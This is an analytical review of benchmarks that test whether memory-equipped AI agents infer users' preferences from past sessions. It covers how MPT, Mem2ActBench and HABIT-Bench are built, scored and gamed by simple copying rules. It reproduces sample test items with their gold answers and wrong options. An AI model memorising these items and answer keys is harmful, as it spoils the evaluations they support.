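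Chen and colleagues do not report separate scores for items that need only a copied value and items that require a choice among returned options, so the published results do not show how much of GPT-4o's average accuracy of 51% came from items that copying can solve. A simple program could estimate this by finding the last call to the same function, reusing its values, and taking only the destination and date from the new request. An agent's score would be evidence of more than copying only if it beat this program's score.

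Agents might also get answers right by guessing, and Chen and colleagues report no results for agents without the history, which would show how often this happens. Every user in the paper's examples who names a payment method chooses a credit card, so an agent that always wrote `credit_card` might get that value right quite often.

Preferences that change over time do not solve the problem either. In one variant, the researchers gave users several successive preferences on the same topic and counted the most recent as correct. This was harder for Qwen3-8B, whose accuracy fell from 31.0% to 18.0%, but whenever the preference maps directly to a parameter, using the latest value still gives the right answer by design. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) similarly tests whether agents act on the latest value, but scores the final state of a simulated world instead of the call.

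APOLLO is still useful. Yoon and colleagues include items in MPT that direct reuse can solve, which they call Recall, partly as a reference for harder ones. A low score on such items is informative because an agent that cannot reuse a payment method is unlikely to judge its user's tastes reliably. Finding out whether the agent forgot the preference or remembered it but failed to act on it requires testing recall and use separately, as some later benchmarks do.

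### Mem2ActBench: facts from several sessions

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mem2ActBench*, spread the needed values over a longer history. They made 400 tasks from 2,029 sessions in five steps:

1. A language model turned two collections of tool-use examples, ToolACE and BFCL, into dialogues. The researchers mixed in ordinary chats from a third collection, OpenAssistant, as interruptions.
2. The model extracted facts from each dialogue, and software grouped them by topic. The model then put each group in order and discarded contradictions, and a sorting algorithm merged the groups into one timeline.
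3. The model chose a tool that suited the facts and filled in its parameters from one or more of them. Its instructions were to "USE THE EXACT ORIGINAL TEXT" for any value it could find in memory.
4. Another model wrote a request that left those values out. For a user who had once mentioned a budget of $500, the request might be "Find a flight that fits the budget I mentioned earlier", with `price=500` as the gold value.
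5. A further model tried to work out the call from the request and the tool's description, without the history. If it succeeded, the researchers dropped the task.

The last step is a control that APOLLO lacks. If Economy were a safe guess for some request, the model without the history would probably guess it, and the task would be removed. Human reviewers also judged that 91.3% of 200 sampled tasks depended on the history. But a task can depend on the history without requiring the agent to infer a preference. For example, nobody could guess the $500 budget, but an agent that finds it in the history can simply copy it.

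In the main experiments, Shen and colleagues gave the agent the correct tool, so that the scores would reflect only how well it filled in the tool's parameters. They compared seven memory systems, each with three sizes of Qwen2.5. With the largest model, which has 72 billion parameters, A-Mem had the highest F1, at 35.9 out of 100. A plain store of past text with a search function scored 35.3, and the weakest system scored 22.4. The average F1 across all seven systems rose from 20.4 with the smallest model to 28.9 with the largest.

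The paper also reports a "tool accuracy" of 87% to 97%, which it defines as choosing the right tool and getting every parameter correct. The figures cannot fit that definition, because in a separate test at most 18.3% of calls were fully correct. They probably measure only whether the agent called the right tool. In the separate test, the agent chose the right tool 94.5% of the time when it was the only one available. Adding four similar tools lowered that rate to 69.8% and the rate of fully correct calls from 18.3% to 14.3%.

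An oracle control then gave the agent exactly the facts each task needed. F1 was 10.0 with no retrieved facts, 30.7 with the best standard search method and 53.8 with the right facts. Shen and colleagues conclude that finding the evidence is the main bottleneck. The results only partly support this, because supplying the right facts closed only about a third of the gap between 30.7 and a perfect score. Some of the many remaining errors may be due to strict scoring of long values, such as web addresses, where one wrong character counts as an error.

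The largest errors occurred when a value appeared nowhere in the history and the agent should have used the tool's default. Agents often made up a plausible value instead, sometimes influenced by unrelated material in the history.

### Whether combining facts is inference

Shen and colleagues describe their tasks as "inference-driven". The tasks do require some understanding of language and the world, but they don't require the agent to form a view of what the user likes. When a user refers to "the budget I mentioned earlier", the agent has to work out which of many facts is relevant, because the user may have mentioned one budget for flights and another for hotels. Some values also need converting, such as "upcoming week" to `days=7` and a plan to visit the Eiffel Tower to `city=Paris`. The 72B model did almost as well on converted values as on those the user had stated directly.

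Suppose a user gave a destination in one session, a date in another and a budget in a third, and now asks for a flight. Without the budget session, the agent wouldn't know the budget but would still know the destination and the date. Each fact fills its own parameter, so combining them only takes three separate look-ups.

The thrifty user's three bookings, by contrast, are all evidence about one missing value, the flight class. Without one of them, Economy is still the best answer, but there is less evidence for it.

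Shen and colleagues also made their users in a way that leaves little to infer. In one of the paper's examples, a user's diet combines facts from five dialogues in two collections. In one dialogue the user is a vegetarian who enjoys croissants and wine, in another they want fish, and in a third every lunch has to be vegan. The language model dropped the request for fish and wrote that the user had moved from a vegetarian diet to a strictly vegan one. No single person made these choices, so they have no common cause for an agent to discover. An agent can learn from this history to order a vegan lunch, but it has no basis for inferring what kind of hotel the user would like.

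## MPT: spreading evidence across sessions and withholding the answer

In MPT (Multi-Session Personalized Tool Calling), unlike in Mem2ActBench, a consistent pattern underlies each user's choices in different areas. In the hardest items, the history never contains the value the agent needs. The current version of the paper by Yoon and colleagues has 4,695 test items built on 459 histories, averaging 15.2 sessions per history and 13.7 turns per session. An earlier version, from April 2026, had only 265 histories, so its figures differ from these.

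### Which preferences count

Yoon and colleagues start by dividing parameters into those that define what the user wants done and those that define how. A destination or a date belongs to the first group, because it depends on the trip and changes from one request to the next. A flight class belongs to the second, because the same person may choose the same class on many trips. A latent preference affects only the second group, and it has to meet three conditions:

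1. It can appear as a value in more than one function. A wish to save money can affect both restaurants and flights, while a liking for aisle seats affects only a few kinds of booking.
2. Different users prefer different values, so no single default suits everyone.
3. It lasts across a user's sessions.

Five preferences made it into the benchmark. They cover 16 combinations of function and parameter:

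| Preference | Values that express it |
|---|---|
| low_cost | cheap restaurant, Compact rental car, one- or two-star hotel, shared ride, free attraction, Economy flight |
| high_cost | Full-size rental car, four- or five-star hotel |
| prefers_star | the same celebrity as a film's actor and a song's artist |
| eco | eco mode on for the air conditioner, the heating and the water heater |
| solo_usage | 1 as the party size for buses, flights, shared rides, events and restaurants |

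The researchers left out a middle level of spending because values such as a moderate price range were rare in their data and hard to interpret.

The moved-value rule can copy a party size of 1 from a restaurant booking to a flight booking, and it works just as well for celebrities and eco mode. It mostly fails for the two cost preferences.

Party size is an odd choice for a lasting preference because the number of passengers, like the destination, usually depends on the trip. Someone who eats lunch alone every working day may still want four seats on the flight to a family holiday, so a sensible assistant would ask before booking a single seat.

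The table is also lopsided because high_cost includes neither an expensive restaurant nor a Business flight, so the only flight class the table supplies is Economy. This weakens the second condition in practice, since the supplied class is the same for every user even though their preferences may differ.

### Three sources of sessions

The researchers reviewed 23 dialogue collections, looking for publicly available English data with separate sessions, tool calls that included values, and at least one preference that met the three conditions. They chose three collections, which differ considerably in how much information they contain about each user.

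The Schema-Guided Dialogue dataset, or SGD, supplies the flights, hotels, restaurants and rental cars. Rastogi, Zang and colleagues (2019) describe it in *Towards Scalable Multi-Domain Conversational Agents*. Two programs, one playing the user and one the assistant, generated an outline of each conversation from a list of tasks, such as finding a restaurant and then a taxi to it. The user program took its values from the service's description or database. A crowd worker then rewrote the outline in natural language, repeating the values exactly. SGD has no user identifiers, so no user continues from one dialogue to the next.

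The films and songs come from recommendation dialogues between people, which Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) translated from Chinese for *DuRecDial 2.0*. One speaker, the seeker, has a written profile that gives their age, city, occupation and tastes. The same seeker appears in several dialogues and accepts or rejects what the other speaker recommends. Of the three sources, this one comes closest to having a user with lasting tastes, though those tastes come from the written profile.

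The household appliances come from *HomeBench*, by Li, Guo and colleagues (2025). They built 100 virtual homes, listed the commands each device could accept, and had GPT-3.5 phrase the commands as a resident's instructions. They picked the commands at random for instructions that involve several devices.

### Composing a user

Yoon and colleagues assembled each history in several steps.

MPT groups DuRecDial dialogues by seeker. It splits each HomeBench instruction with several commands into separate sessions and treats them as one user's. For SGD, it groups unrelated dialogues into synthetic users.

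The HomeBench sessions therefore began as parts of a single request. In the original data, those parts had no common motive, and only the water heater had an eco mode. Yoon and colleagues added the setting to the air conditioner and the heating, reasoning that such appliances normally have one, and wrote new turns of dialogue. An agent that notices eco mode is on in two appliances has found a pattern that the researchers added to the data.

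**Removing stated preferences.** To keep the preferences latent, the researchers discarded 469 DuRecDial dialogues in which the seeker gave a preference as a reason or revealed a rejection. They also dropped 388 calls in chains of repeated recommendations, for example when a seeker had already seen the film. When a seeker put off a suggestion with a phrase like "another time", the researchers changed the reply to an acceptance. This probably made some seekers more consistent than the people who played them, since the phrase may well have been a polite refusal. The researchers kept exchanges in which a seeker refused outright but recorded no call for them. This left 705 seekers, each with one favourite celebrity.

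**Assigning the preference.** For each preference, the researchers made a pool of users whose choices all fitted it, excluding anyone with even one conflicting value. The supporting sessions in a history all come from one pool and must show the preference in at least two functions, so a habit of booking cheap restaurants is not enough on its own.

This reverses the usual order, in which a thrifty person wants to save money and then books a compact car. In the SGD part of MPT, a program picked the compact car without any motive, and the researchers made the user thrifty afterward by grouping that dialogue with others like it.

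In some histories, every relevant choice supports the same preference. In others, the researchers added sessions from a user in the opposing pool. For example, a low_cost history might include a luxury hotel chosen by a high_cost user, and a history about one film star might include songs by another. This produced 46 mixed groups from SGD and 115 from DuRecDial. The eco preference has no opposite because the data contains no value for switching it off, and the researchers did not treat group travel as the opposite of travelling alone.

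They could also add unrelated sessions from users who had a different preference or none. They shuffled all these users' sessions together but kept each user's sessions in their original order.

In every mixed history, supporting choices must outnumber competing ones. A user who makes three cheap choices and two luxurious ones therefore counts as low_cost. MPT excludes tied histories, such as two of each.

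The majority rule guarantees a single answer but not a convincing one. Suppose a thrifty user picks the cheap option 80% of the time and an indifferent user picks it half the time. The probability of one particular record with three cheap and two luxurious choices is

thrifty: 0.8³ × 0.2² ≈ 0.020

indifferent: 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031

So the record is about one and a half times as likely to come from someone who does not care about price as from someone who does. The 80% is an assumption, but the point holds for any narrow majority. An agent that concluded the user had no clear preference would be reasoning well but still miss the gold answer.

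Under the majority rule, an agent has to recognise that a one-star hotel and a shared ride both point to low cost, which takes more than copying. It then only needs to count the sessions that support each preference. The competing sessions come from a different synthetic user, so they contain no hidden reason, such as an anniversary, that a more thoughtful agent could find and use to discount them.

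Each mixed history comes in two orders. One puts all the competing sessions before the supporting ones, so the latest relevant choice agrees with the gold preference. The other is a random shuffle. Neither deliberately puts the competing sessions last, which would be harder for an agent that gives too much weight to recent choices.

### Recall, Induction and Transfer

The researchers wrote the requests separately from the histories and then paired them. An item's type depends on how often the history contains the value that the request leaves out. Take a user who asks for a flight from London to Paris without mentioning a class:

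| Type | Flight classes in the history | Other evidence | Gold value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Economy in several sessions | Not needed | Economy, because it recurs |
| Induction | Economy once | Low-cost choices in other functions | Economy, because the user prefers low cost |
| Transfer | None | Low-cost choices in other functions | Economy, because the user prefers low cost |

The same history can produce all three types of item. If a user has rented compact cars four times, stayed in one cheap hotel and never taken a flight, a request for a car is a Recall item, a request for a hotel is an Induction item and a request for a flight is a Transfer item. The flight request would still be a Transfer item if the user had booked flights before, as long as none of those calls set a class.

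Yoon and colleagues argue for Induction because a single past choice could be either a habit or an accident. One Economy ticket might reflect a thrifty traveller or a full Business cabin, so the agent should check it against the user's other choices. But an agent that copies the ticket gives the same answer as one that checks it, so the item can distinguish them only if the history also includes a competing flight class.

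Only Transfer matches the original flight example, in which there was no past flight class to copy.

Here is how the items divide by type and by the preference that the gold value expresses:

| Preference in the gold value | Recall | Induction | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| low_cost | 48 | 442 | 590 |
| high_cost | 5 | 64 | 44 |
| prefers_star | 463 | 1,016 | 372 |
| eco | 261 | 242 | 160 |
| solo_usage | 67 | 130 | 143 |
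| Other | 531 | 50 | 67 |
| All items | 1,375 | 1,944 | 1,376 |

Most Transfer items about cost are about saving money, so an agent that assumed every user was thrifty would pick the right side in 590 of 634 cases (93%) without reading any sessions. If it also always turned eco mode on and booked for one person, it would have the gold value for 893 of the 1,376 Transfer items (65%). Real models may not guess this consistently, and such an agent would lose marks for filling in values that should stay empty. Still, unusual preferences are the better test here too, but MPT has few high_cost items.

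About a third of the histories (164 of 459) support more than one preference, and some support as many as four. These 164 histories produce 2,432 items, slightly more than half of the total. An agent given one of them may have to record that a user is both thrifty and fond of a particular singer, then use only the preference that matters for the request.

### How much the request gives away

MPT has 2,308 context-guided queries and 2,387 context-free queries. In a context-guided query, the current session has already supplied some details. For example, the user says "Book a flight for my trip", the agent asks where from and where to, and the user answers London to Paris. A context-free query contains only the opening sentence.

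The difference matters mainly for scoring. The context-guided version is scored like the earlier example, where an agent that copied the two cities and wrote Business had an F1 of 0.67. Yoon and colleagues therefore also report separate F1 scores for the values the user stated and those the user left out.

In the context-free version, the gold call contains no origin or destination because neither the request nor the user's preferences supply them. An agent that wrote only `GetFlights(flight_class=Economy)` would be fully correct. A real assistant would have to ask where the user was going before booking a flight, so context-free items are better understood as testing whether an agent can supply one missing value than as simulating a booking.

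### How MPT fixes the gold answer

For a Recall item, the gold answer is whatever value recurs in the user's history for the parameter being tested, even if it doesn't express any of the five preferences. If a user keeps flying with one airline or keeps setting the heating to the same temperature, that airline or temperature is the gold answer. Most of the 531 Recall items under "Other" are probably of this kind. MPT has no queries about a parameter if two different values for it both recur in the history, so there is no Recall item about flight class for a user with three Economy and two Business flights.

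For Induction and Transfer items, the researchers find the majority preference in the history and look up the matching value in their table of preferences. For a low_cost user who asks for a flight, that value is Economy.

No user ever made that choice, so MPT has no real booking to check the agent's answer against. In a study of real bookings, a researcher could hide a flight that a person had taken, show the agent everything else, and see whether it predicted the class. A right answer on a Transfer item shows that the agent's generalisation matches the table, but a given traveller may behave differently. Someone might eat cheaply and stay in hostels to afford a better seat on a long flight.

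Sometimes the right answer is to leave a parameter empty. The researchers wrote requests and histories separately, so a request about flight class may be paired with a history that contains only songs and weather checks. That history gives no reason to choose a class, so the gold call omits the parameter, and an agent that writes Economy loses marks. This rule is sensible because it distinguishes an agent that has evidence for Economy from one that always guesses it, which ordinary Transfer items cannot do.

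But these items are few. They fall under "Other" in the table, and the two harder types have only 117 "Other" items between them, out of 3,320. Even if the gold answer is empty in all 117, that is 3.5%, so an agent that never leaves anything blank would lose little in the overall average.

### Measuring interference

Histories also differ in how clearly they show the preference. Yoon and colleagues summarise this with an evidence interference score:

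I = (4C + 0.25U) / (R + 4C + 0.25U)

R is the number of supporting observations, C the number of competing ones, and U the number of unrelated ones. The score is 0 when every observation supports the preference, and approaches 1 as competing and unrelated observations increasingly outnumber supporting ones.

Suppose a user has made three low-cost choices and one luxury hotel booking, with eight further observations that have nothing to do with cost. Then R = 3, C = 1 and U = 8:

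I = (4 × 1 + 0.25 × 8) / (3 + 4 × 1 + 0.25 × 8) = 6/9 ≈ 0.67

One competing observation counts as much as sixteen unrelated ones. Without the luxury hotel, the score would be 2/5 = 0.40. With the hotel but without the eight unrelated observations, it would be 4/7 ≈ 0.57.

The researchers chose the order of the weights by argument. A competing choice suggests a different answer, so it should do more harm than a supporting choice does good, while an unrelated one only gives the model more to read. The particular numbers, 4 and 0.25, need more support. To check them, the researchers took results from five models that received full histories (GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-OSS-20B, Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3-8B) and fitted a straight line between the share of each kind of evidence and the F1 score on omitted values. These are the average changes in F1 for a rise of 0.1 in each share:

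| Share that rises by 0.1 | Change in F1, in points | Size relative to supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting | +5.9 | 1 |
| Competing | −23.0 | 3.91 |
| Unrelated | −1.4 | 0.245 |

The last column is very close to 1, 4 and 0.25, but Yoon and colleagues rightly describe the match as an after-the-fact agreement and do not claim to have derived the weights from it.

The three shares add up to 1, so if competing evidence rises from 20% to 30% of a history, the combined share of supporting and unrelated evidence must fall by 10 percentage points. Fitting a separate line to each share does not show how much of the drop in F1 came from each change. The researchers also added competing sessions only for cost and celebrity preferences, so a history with many of them is less likely to be about appliances or party size. Some of the apparent harm from competing evidence may therefore arise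 because cost and celebrity preferences are harder. The formula does not require a slope on a percentage to equal a weight on a count, so the closeness of the numbers is partly luck.

The researchers use the score only to rank items of the same type and divide them into five groups of increasing difficulty. Only the ratio of the weights, 16 to 1, affects this ranking. Let x = (4C + 0.25U) / R. Then I = x / (1 + x), which rises whenever x does, so I and x give the same ranking. Doubling both weights would double every x and leave the order unchanged.

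When the researchers varied that ratio between 8 to 1 and 32 to 1, the new rankings had an average correlation of at least 0.967 with the original. The order changed more at 2 to 1 and at 128 to 1. So the difficulty groups are fairly stable if competing evidence is roughly 10 to 30 times as disruptive as unrelated evidence.

The score also gives all competing evidence equal weight. A luxury hotel and a Business flight would each count as one observation. But for an Induction item about flight class, the Business flight is a bigger problem, because an agent could copy it directly into the call.

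### What the 19 annotators checked

Nineteen unpaid volunteers checked the table of preferences. For cost, each sorted 27 values from 12 functions. For party size, they sorted the numbers 1 to 4 into solo use, group use or neither.

Besides the 89.7% agreement on cost already mentioned, they agreed with the researchers in 97.4% of cases for party size. If everyone judged every value, that is about 460 of 513 judgements and 74 of 76. They also agreed with one another. The researchers measured this with Fleiss' kappa:

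κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means people agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. Kappa was 0.701 for cost and 0.880 for party size. The researchers did not test the other two preferences, since a value like eco mode leaves little to interpret.

The survey led the researchers to make one change to the benchmark. They dropped group travel as a preference because several volunteers pointed out that a party of two could be a couple as easily as a group.

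These are good results, but the volunteers judged only whether a given value is cheap. A Transfer item also depends on whether a person who makes cheap choices in some areas will want the cheap option in another. For example, nearly everyone would call a shared ride a way to save money, but many people who look for cheap restaurants would rather not share a taxi with strangers. To test this, the researchers could have shown the volunteers whole histories and asked them to choose the flight class, with "can't tell" as an option. High agreement on that task would be much stronger support for the gold answers.

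### Users who never change

Yoon and colleagues state that the users in MPT are constructed and correspond to no real people. The researchers therefore know exactly what evidence each history contains, can vary the amount of it, and don't put anyone's private bookings at risk. But a high score would show skill only with users of this kind, and real users may differ.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found large differences between simulated and real users in a related setting. It compared 31 language models playing users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks, with the same agent. The simulated users were more alike and more cooperative than the people. They gave more information at the start and objected less when things went wrong, which can change how often the agent succeeds. MPT has no simulated user replying to the agent, so these particular distortions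 do not apply to it, but claims about real people still need separate tests with real people.

MPT's most important simplification is probably its third condition, that preferences last. Yin and colleagues made a similar choice in the main part of UserToolBench and left most of the harder cases to future work, including changes of preference, temporary exceptions and priorities that depend on the situation. Real histories contain many of these. A user might book six cheap hotels as a student and then, after starting a well-paid job, five expensive ones. A count of the bookings favors cheap hotels by six to five, but most people who saw the dates would book an expensive one.

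## HABIT-Bench: habits with exceptions, changes and rejected suggestions

HABIT-Bench, which Zhang and colleagues released in October 2026, includes the changes and exceptions to habits that MPT leaves out. It has 3,328 questions about 114 invented users, whose histories add up to 37,152 sessions. Each question contains a new request and four possible actions, and the agent must pick the one that the user's history supports. The agent makes no tool calls, so the benchmark tests only its choice of action.

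| Domain | Users | Sessions | Questions | Example of a habit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 30 | 3,900 | 630 | How to cut and serve raw vegetables |
| Finance | 36 | 19,440 | 1,368 | What to do when a bank card goes missing |
| Software | 18 | 9,720 | 680 | When to escalate a support case |
| Travel | 30 | 4,092 | 650 | Which hotel facilities matter |

The researchers took the subject matter from existing dialogue collections, such as customers' chats with a bank, and invented everything that connects one session to the next. Most sessions have nothing to do with the habits. In Finance, 83% of sessions have no annotation about a habit.

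### The parts of a habit

MPT describes a preference with a single label, such as low_cost. A habit in HABIT-Bench has five parts, which together make up its state. One of the food users, for example, has a usual way of cutting raw vegetables:

| Part | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default | What the user normally wants | Diagonal slivers in a loose band |
| Scope | Where the default applies | Ordinary servings, but not shared platters, which get small cubes in separate patches |
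| Exceptions | One-off departures from the default | Half-moons for one salad packed in advance |
| Validity | The period in which the default holds | From June 2025, when the user chose it |
| Endorsement | Whether the user accepted it | The user picked it and later confirmed it |

An exception leaves the default in place, so this user still wants slivers the day after packing the salad. A replacement sets a new default from a particular date onward.

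Let Z(τ) be the states of all the user's habits at time τ. The gold answer is

a* = Resolve(x, A, Z(τ))

where x is the request, A is the set of four options and τ is the time the request is about. Resolve stands for finding the habits that matter to the request, checking their scope, exceptions and dates, and returning the one option that fits. Some requests are about a past date, so the user's newest choice can be wrong.

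### Splitting one choice across sessions

In the food domain, ten sessions establish each habit:

1. One session lists two options in order, and the user leaves the choice open.
2. A much later session records which of the two the user picked.
3. Three sessions show the user applying that choice again.
4. Two sessions mark the edge of its scope, one on each side.
5. One session contains a one-off exception.
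6. In one session, the user goes over the options without settling anything.
7. In one session, the assistant suggests something else and the user rejects it.

Every food user has seven habits, which makes 70 sessions, and the researchers added 60 ordinary ones.

For the raw vegetables, session 12 lists half-moons and then diagonal slivers. In session 54, almost three months later, the user asks for "the second option from the earlier pair". An agent can't copy the cut from session 54, which doesn't name it, or tell from session 12 alone which of the two cuts is right, so it has to find both sessions and combine the information in them.

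This makes copying harder, but the join still produces a value that the user chose, so an agent can find it without knowing why the user likes diagonal slivers. In this example the agent can also skip the join, because session 59 applies the choice to another dish and names the slivers.

Finance and Software rely more on the join, and all their questions involve two or three habits. A question about two habits may therefore need four sessions, two for the lists and two for the picks. If a search found each session 60% of the time (an invented figure), independently of the others, it would find all four only 0.6⁴ ≈ 13% of the time.

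### A finance question from start to finish

One finance user has a habit for reviewing the account and another for dealing with a lost card:

| Date | Sessions | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| February and March 2021 | 8 and 26 | Two lists appear. For reviews: (1) unusual entries, then the conclusion, or (2) a chronological timeline. For cards: (1) verify activity, lock and escalate, or (2) freeze, review securely, then decide on a replacement. The user leaves both open. |
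| March and April 2023 | 263 and 272 | The user picks the first review routine and the second card routine. |
| April and May 2023 | 278 and 284 | New lists include a review that starts with the conclusion, and immediate locking of the card. The user leaves both open. |
| May and June 2025 | 533 and 536 | The user confirms both of these new routines. |

After all this, a card goes missing. The user asks for the record that was correct at 4 p.m. on 16 May 2023, covering both the card and the account review. The agent chooses among four combinations:

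| Option | Card | Review | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lock | Conclusion first | Both routines date from 2025 |
| B | Freeze | Conclusion first | The review routine dates from 2025 |
| C | Lock | Unusual entries first | The card routine dates from 2025 |
| D | Freeze | Unusual entries first | None |

To reach D, the agent has to combine the picks from spring 2023 with the lists from 2021. It then has to take into account that by 16 May the user had seen the new routines but not yet accepted them, and that the acceptance in 2025 does not change what was true in 2023.

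An agent picks A if it copies the latest confirmed choice, or if it treats the new routines as accepted as soon as they appear on a list. The options distinguish a mistake about cards from a mistake about reviews, but they don't show which of these two reasons led an agent to choose A.

An agent can answer the question with a simple rule, the latest-value rule with a cut-off, which selects the last choice the user confirmed before the date in the request. The agent must keep careful records, but it doesn't need a general view of what the user wants from a bank.

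### Other kinds of wrong option

All three wrong options in the finance question are mistakes about timing. The food user's question tests other errors. The user is making a platter of raw cucumber and carrot and asks how to cut them:

| Option | Where it comes from | Copying rule that leads to it |
|---|---|---|
| Small cubes in separate patches (gold answer) | Session 60, a shared platter | Most similar request |
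| Diagonal slivers in a loose band | The default, stretched beyond its scope | Most frequent value |
| Half-moons near the edge | Session 79, the packed salad | Latest value |
| Rounds scattered over the surface | Nothing in the sessions shown | None |

This test distinguishes the copying rules well, since each leads to a different option. It is less good at distinguishing copying from inference, because an agent that finds the earlier platter can repeat what the user accepted then. A question about serving cheese or fruit on a platter would require the agent to infer that the user wants pieces that guests can pick up one at a time.

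The exception also comes with a reason, unlike MPT's competing evidence. The user says that half-moons are for this container only, so an agent that reads the sentence can avoid counting them as a change of habit.

Software questions include alternatives that the assistant proposed and the user never accepted. An agent that stores every routine in the log as the user's own would mistake these for the user's habits. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same failure. Habits also change most often in software, with 71 replacements among 18 users, so an outdated routine can look well established.

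Zhang and colleagues report how often models were right, but not which wrong options they chose. A model that always applied defaults too broadly could therefore have the same score as one that always used outdated routines. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) does report which wrong options models chose when preferences had changed. Its questions have five options, one of which matches the user's old preference. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the four wrong options, 25% would match the old preference. The average for 25 models was 29.2%, and all 25 were above 25%.

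### Results with and without memory systems

The two main models were Qwen3-235B-A22B, from 2025, and GLM-5.3-Flash. DataNorth's *Z.ai releases GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) describes the second as a low-cost model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. Neither was among the strongest available by December 2026. In each run, the same model answered the questions and did any summarising or note-taking that the memory system needed. A blind guess is right 25% of the time. The averages below give the four domains equal weight.

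| What the agent sees of the history | Food | Finance | Software | Travel | Average, GLM | Average, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.81 | 22.95 | 22.50 | 32.46 | 25.43 | 24.77 |
| Latest ten sessions | 18.25 | 25.88 | 22.94 | 41.85 | 27.23 | 24.95 |
| Sessions that share words with the request | 31.90 | 27.19 | 24.12 | 48.62 | 32.96 | 32.50 |
| Sessions closest in meaning | 30.32 | 24.85 | 24.12 | 53.54 | 33.21 | 31.32 |
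| A-MEM, the best memory system | 27.94 | 28.29 | 25.15 | 53.08 | 33.61 | 33.06 |
| Compressed history | 45.56 | 33.77 | 37.50 | 51.08 | 41.98 | 30.99 |

The domain columns are for GLM. A-MEM, which stores sessions as linked notes, did best of eight memory systems with both models, but beat the best simple search by only about half a point. In a separate run with Qwen3-8B, building the notes for 32 users took 108 million tokens, or about 3.4 million per user.

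GLM did best with the compressed history, which combines a running summary of older sessions with the full text of recent ones. The comparison with the memory systems is uneven because the compressed history gives the model far more to read. In runs with Qwen3-32B, it averaged about 33,000 tokens per question, while six of the memory systems supplied between 107 and 2,934. Still, GLM's result suggests that those systems discarded information it could have used.

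Qwen did worse with the compressed history than with A-MEM, and in Finance it scored 20.5%, below random guessing. The much smaller Qwen3-8B scored 20.8% in the same condition, with a 95% interval of 18.1% to 23.6%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. A summary that keeps only the user's current routines would push scores below random guessing on questions about a past date, because it would lead the model to the newest choice, but the scores alone aren't enough to confirm that this happened.

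GLM could probably have done better under other settings. Zhang and colleagues limited both models to 40,000 tokens and ran GLM at low reasoning effort, whereas Z.ai's *Model Overview* gives GLM's input limit as a million tokens and recommends maximum reasoning effort.

In Finance and Software, the memory systems barely improved on guessing with either model. These two domains make up 62% of the questions and count for half of the average score. Zhang and colleagues say that both mostly test whether an agent can reconstruct decisions and keep them up to date. A low average on HABIT-Bench is therefore weaker evidence that an agent fails to infer people's preferences than the word "habit" suggests.

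The travel tasks come closest to testing that ability. In one example, a user accepts a higher price and extra rides for a quieter hotel with a pool, a gym and a hot tub, and months later moves hotels for the same facilities. In the new request, the agent must choose between two places at the same price, one with all three facilities and one with a sauna instead of the hot tub. Nobody has told the agent that these facilities matter in general, but it could still get this part right by matching the words "hot tub".

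The paper gives separate scores for travel questions about inducing a habit, but only with Qwen3-8B. The eight memory systems scored between 35.2% and 38.9%. These percentages are consistent with just 54 questions, which would put the best and worst systems two answers apart.

### What a model can guess without the history

A high score in the first row of the table, where the model sees no history, would mean that the model can work out the answer from the options alone. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025) gave models the options of standard multiple-choice tests without the questions, and every model scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a set of elementary-level questions.

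Zhang and colleagues dropped food habits that amounted to general safety rules, since any sensible model would follow those. They adapted all four options to the dish in the request, so that the right one would not be the only one physically possible. In Finance, every option has to cover every part of the request. For Travel, they ran checks without the history to catch options that would look best for any user.

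The precautions worked in three domains, where both models scored between 22% and 25% without the history. In Travel, GLM scored 32.5%. On 650 questions, that is too far above 25% to be luck, so some of the right answers there must be easier to guess without any information about the user. The better baseline for GLM's 53.1% with A-MEM is therefore 32.5% rather than 25%, and the gain is still over 20 points.

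Li and colleagues were stricter with HorizonBench. They kept a question only if five models all got it wrong without the full history, which removed more than 90% of the candidates. This filter also favours questions whose right answer looks unappealing. Ten of the 25 models scored below the 20% expected from random guessing, so chance is no longer a useful baseline. The milder checks in HABIT-Bench let some guessable questions through but make the scores easier to interpret.

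Under either approach, a model that has trained on similar questions might still guess well. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) trained a small model to choose answers from the options alone, and it reached 83% on one version of TruthfulQA. The 210 food habits in HABIT-Bench come from 20 templates, so each template is used about ten times. A model trained on some of the users might learn which actions tend to be right for the others.

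### Supplying the evidence, then the answer

Two oracle controls help to locate the failures. The first gives the model the sessions that the researchers had annotated as evidence. The second gives it the private habit state together with the required action. With Qwen3-235B, the scores were:

| What the model receives | Food | Finance | Software | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No history | 22.4 | 23.5 | 24.9 | 28.3 |
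| A-MEM's notes | 42.7 | 22.4 | 25.7 | 41.4 |
| Annotated evidence | 58.3 | 42.9 | 39.3 | 55.5 |
| Habit state and required action | 98.4 | 98.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 |

The step from A-MEM's notes to the annotated evidence is worth 14 to 20 points, so part of the trouble is finding the right sessions. Retrieval figures from Qwen3-32B agree with this. With A-MEM, at least one of the first five sessions was relevant for 41.4% of questions, and for 16.2% the model had a relevant session and also answered correctly. Its overall accuracy was 31.5%. Roughly, then:

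right answers with a relevant session: 16.2 / 41.4 ≈ 39%

right answers without one: (31.5 − 16.2) / (100 − 41.4) ≈ 26%

Without a relevant session, the model did about as well as guessing. This is a rough calculation because the published figures do not all cover the same questions.

Models score 40 to 60 points higher with the habit state than with the annotated evidence, a much larger gap. This gap doesn't isolate failures to infer the habit, because the habit state gives the model several kinds of help at once. The model no longer has to match "the second" to an item in its list, work out which routine was in force on the date in question, or decide whether the new request falls within the habit's scope. It is also told the required action, so it only has to find the matching option. The 99% score shows only that it can do this last step.

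Researchers could separate these steps by giving the model the default, scope, exceptions and dates, but not the action, much as Xu and colleagues did with their household robots.

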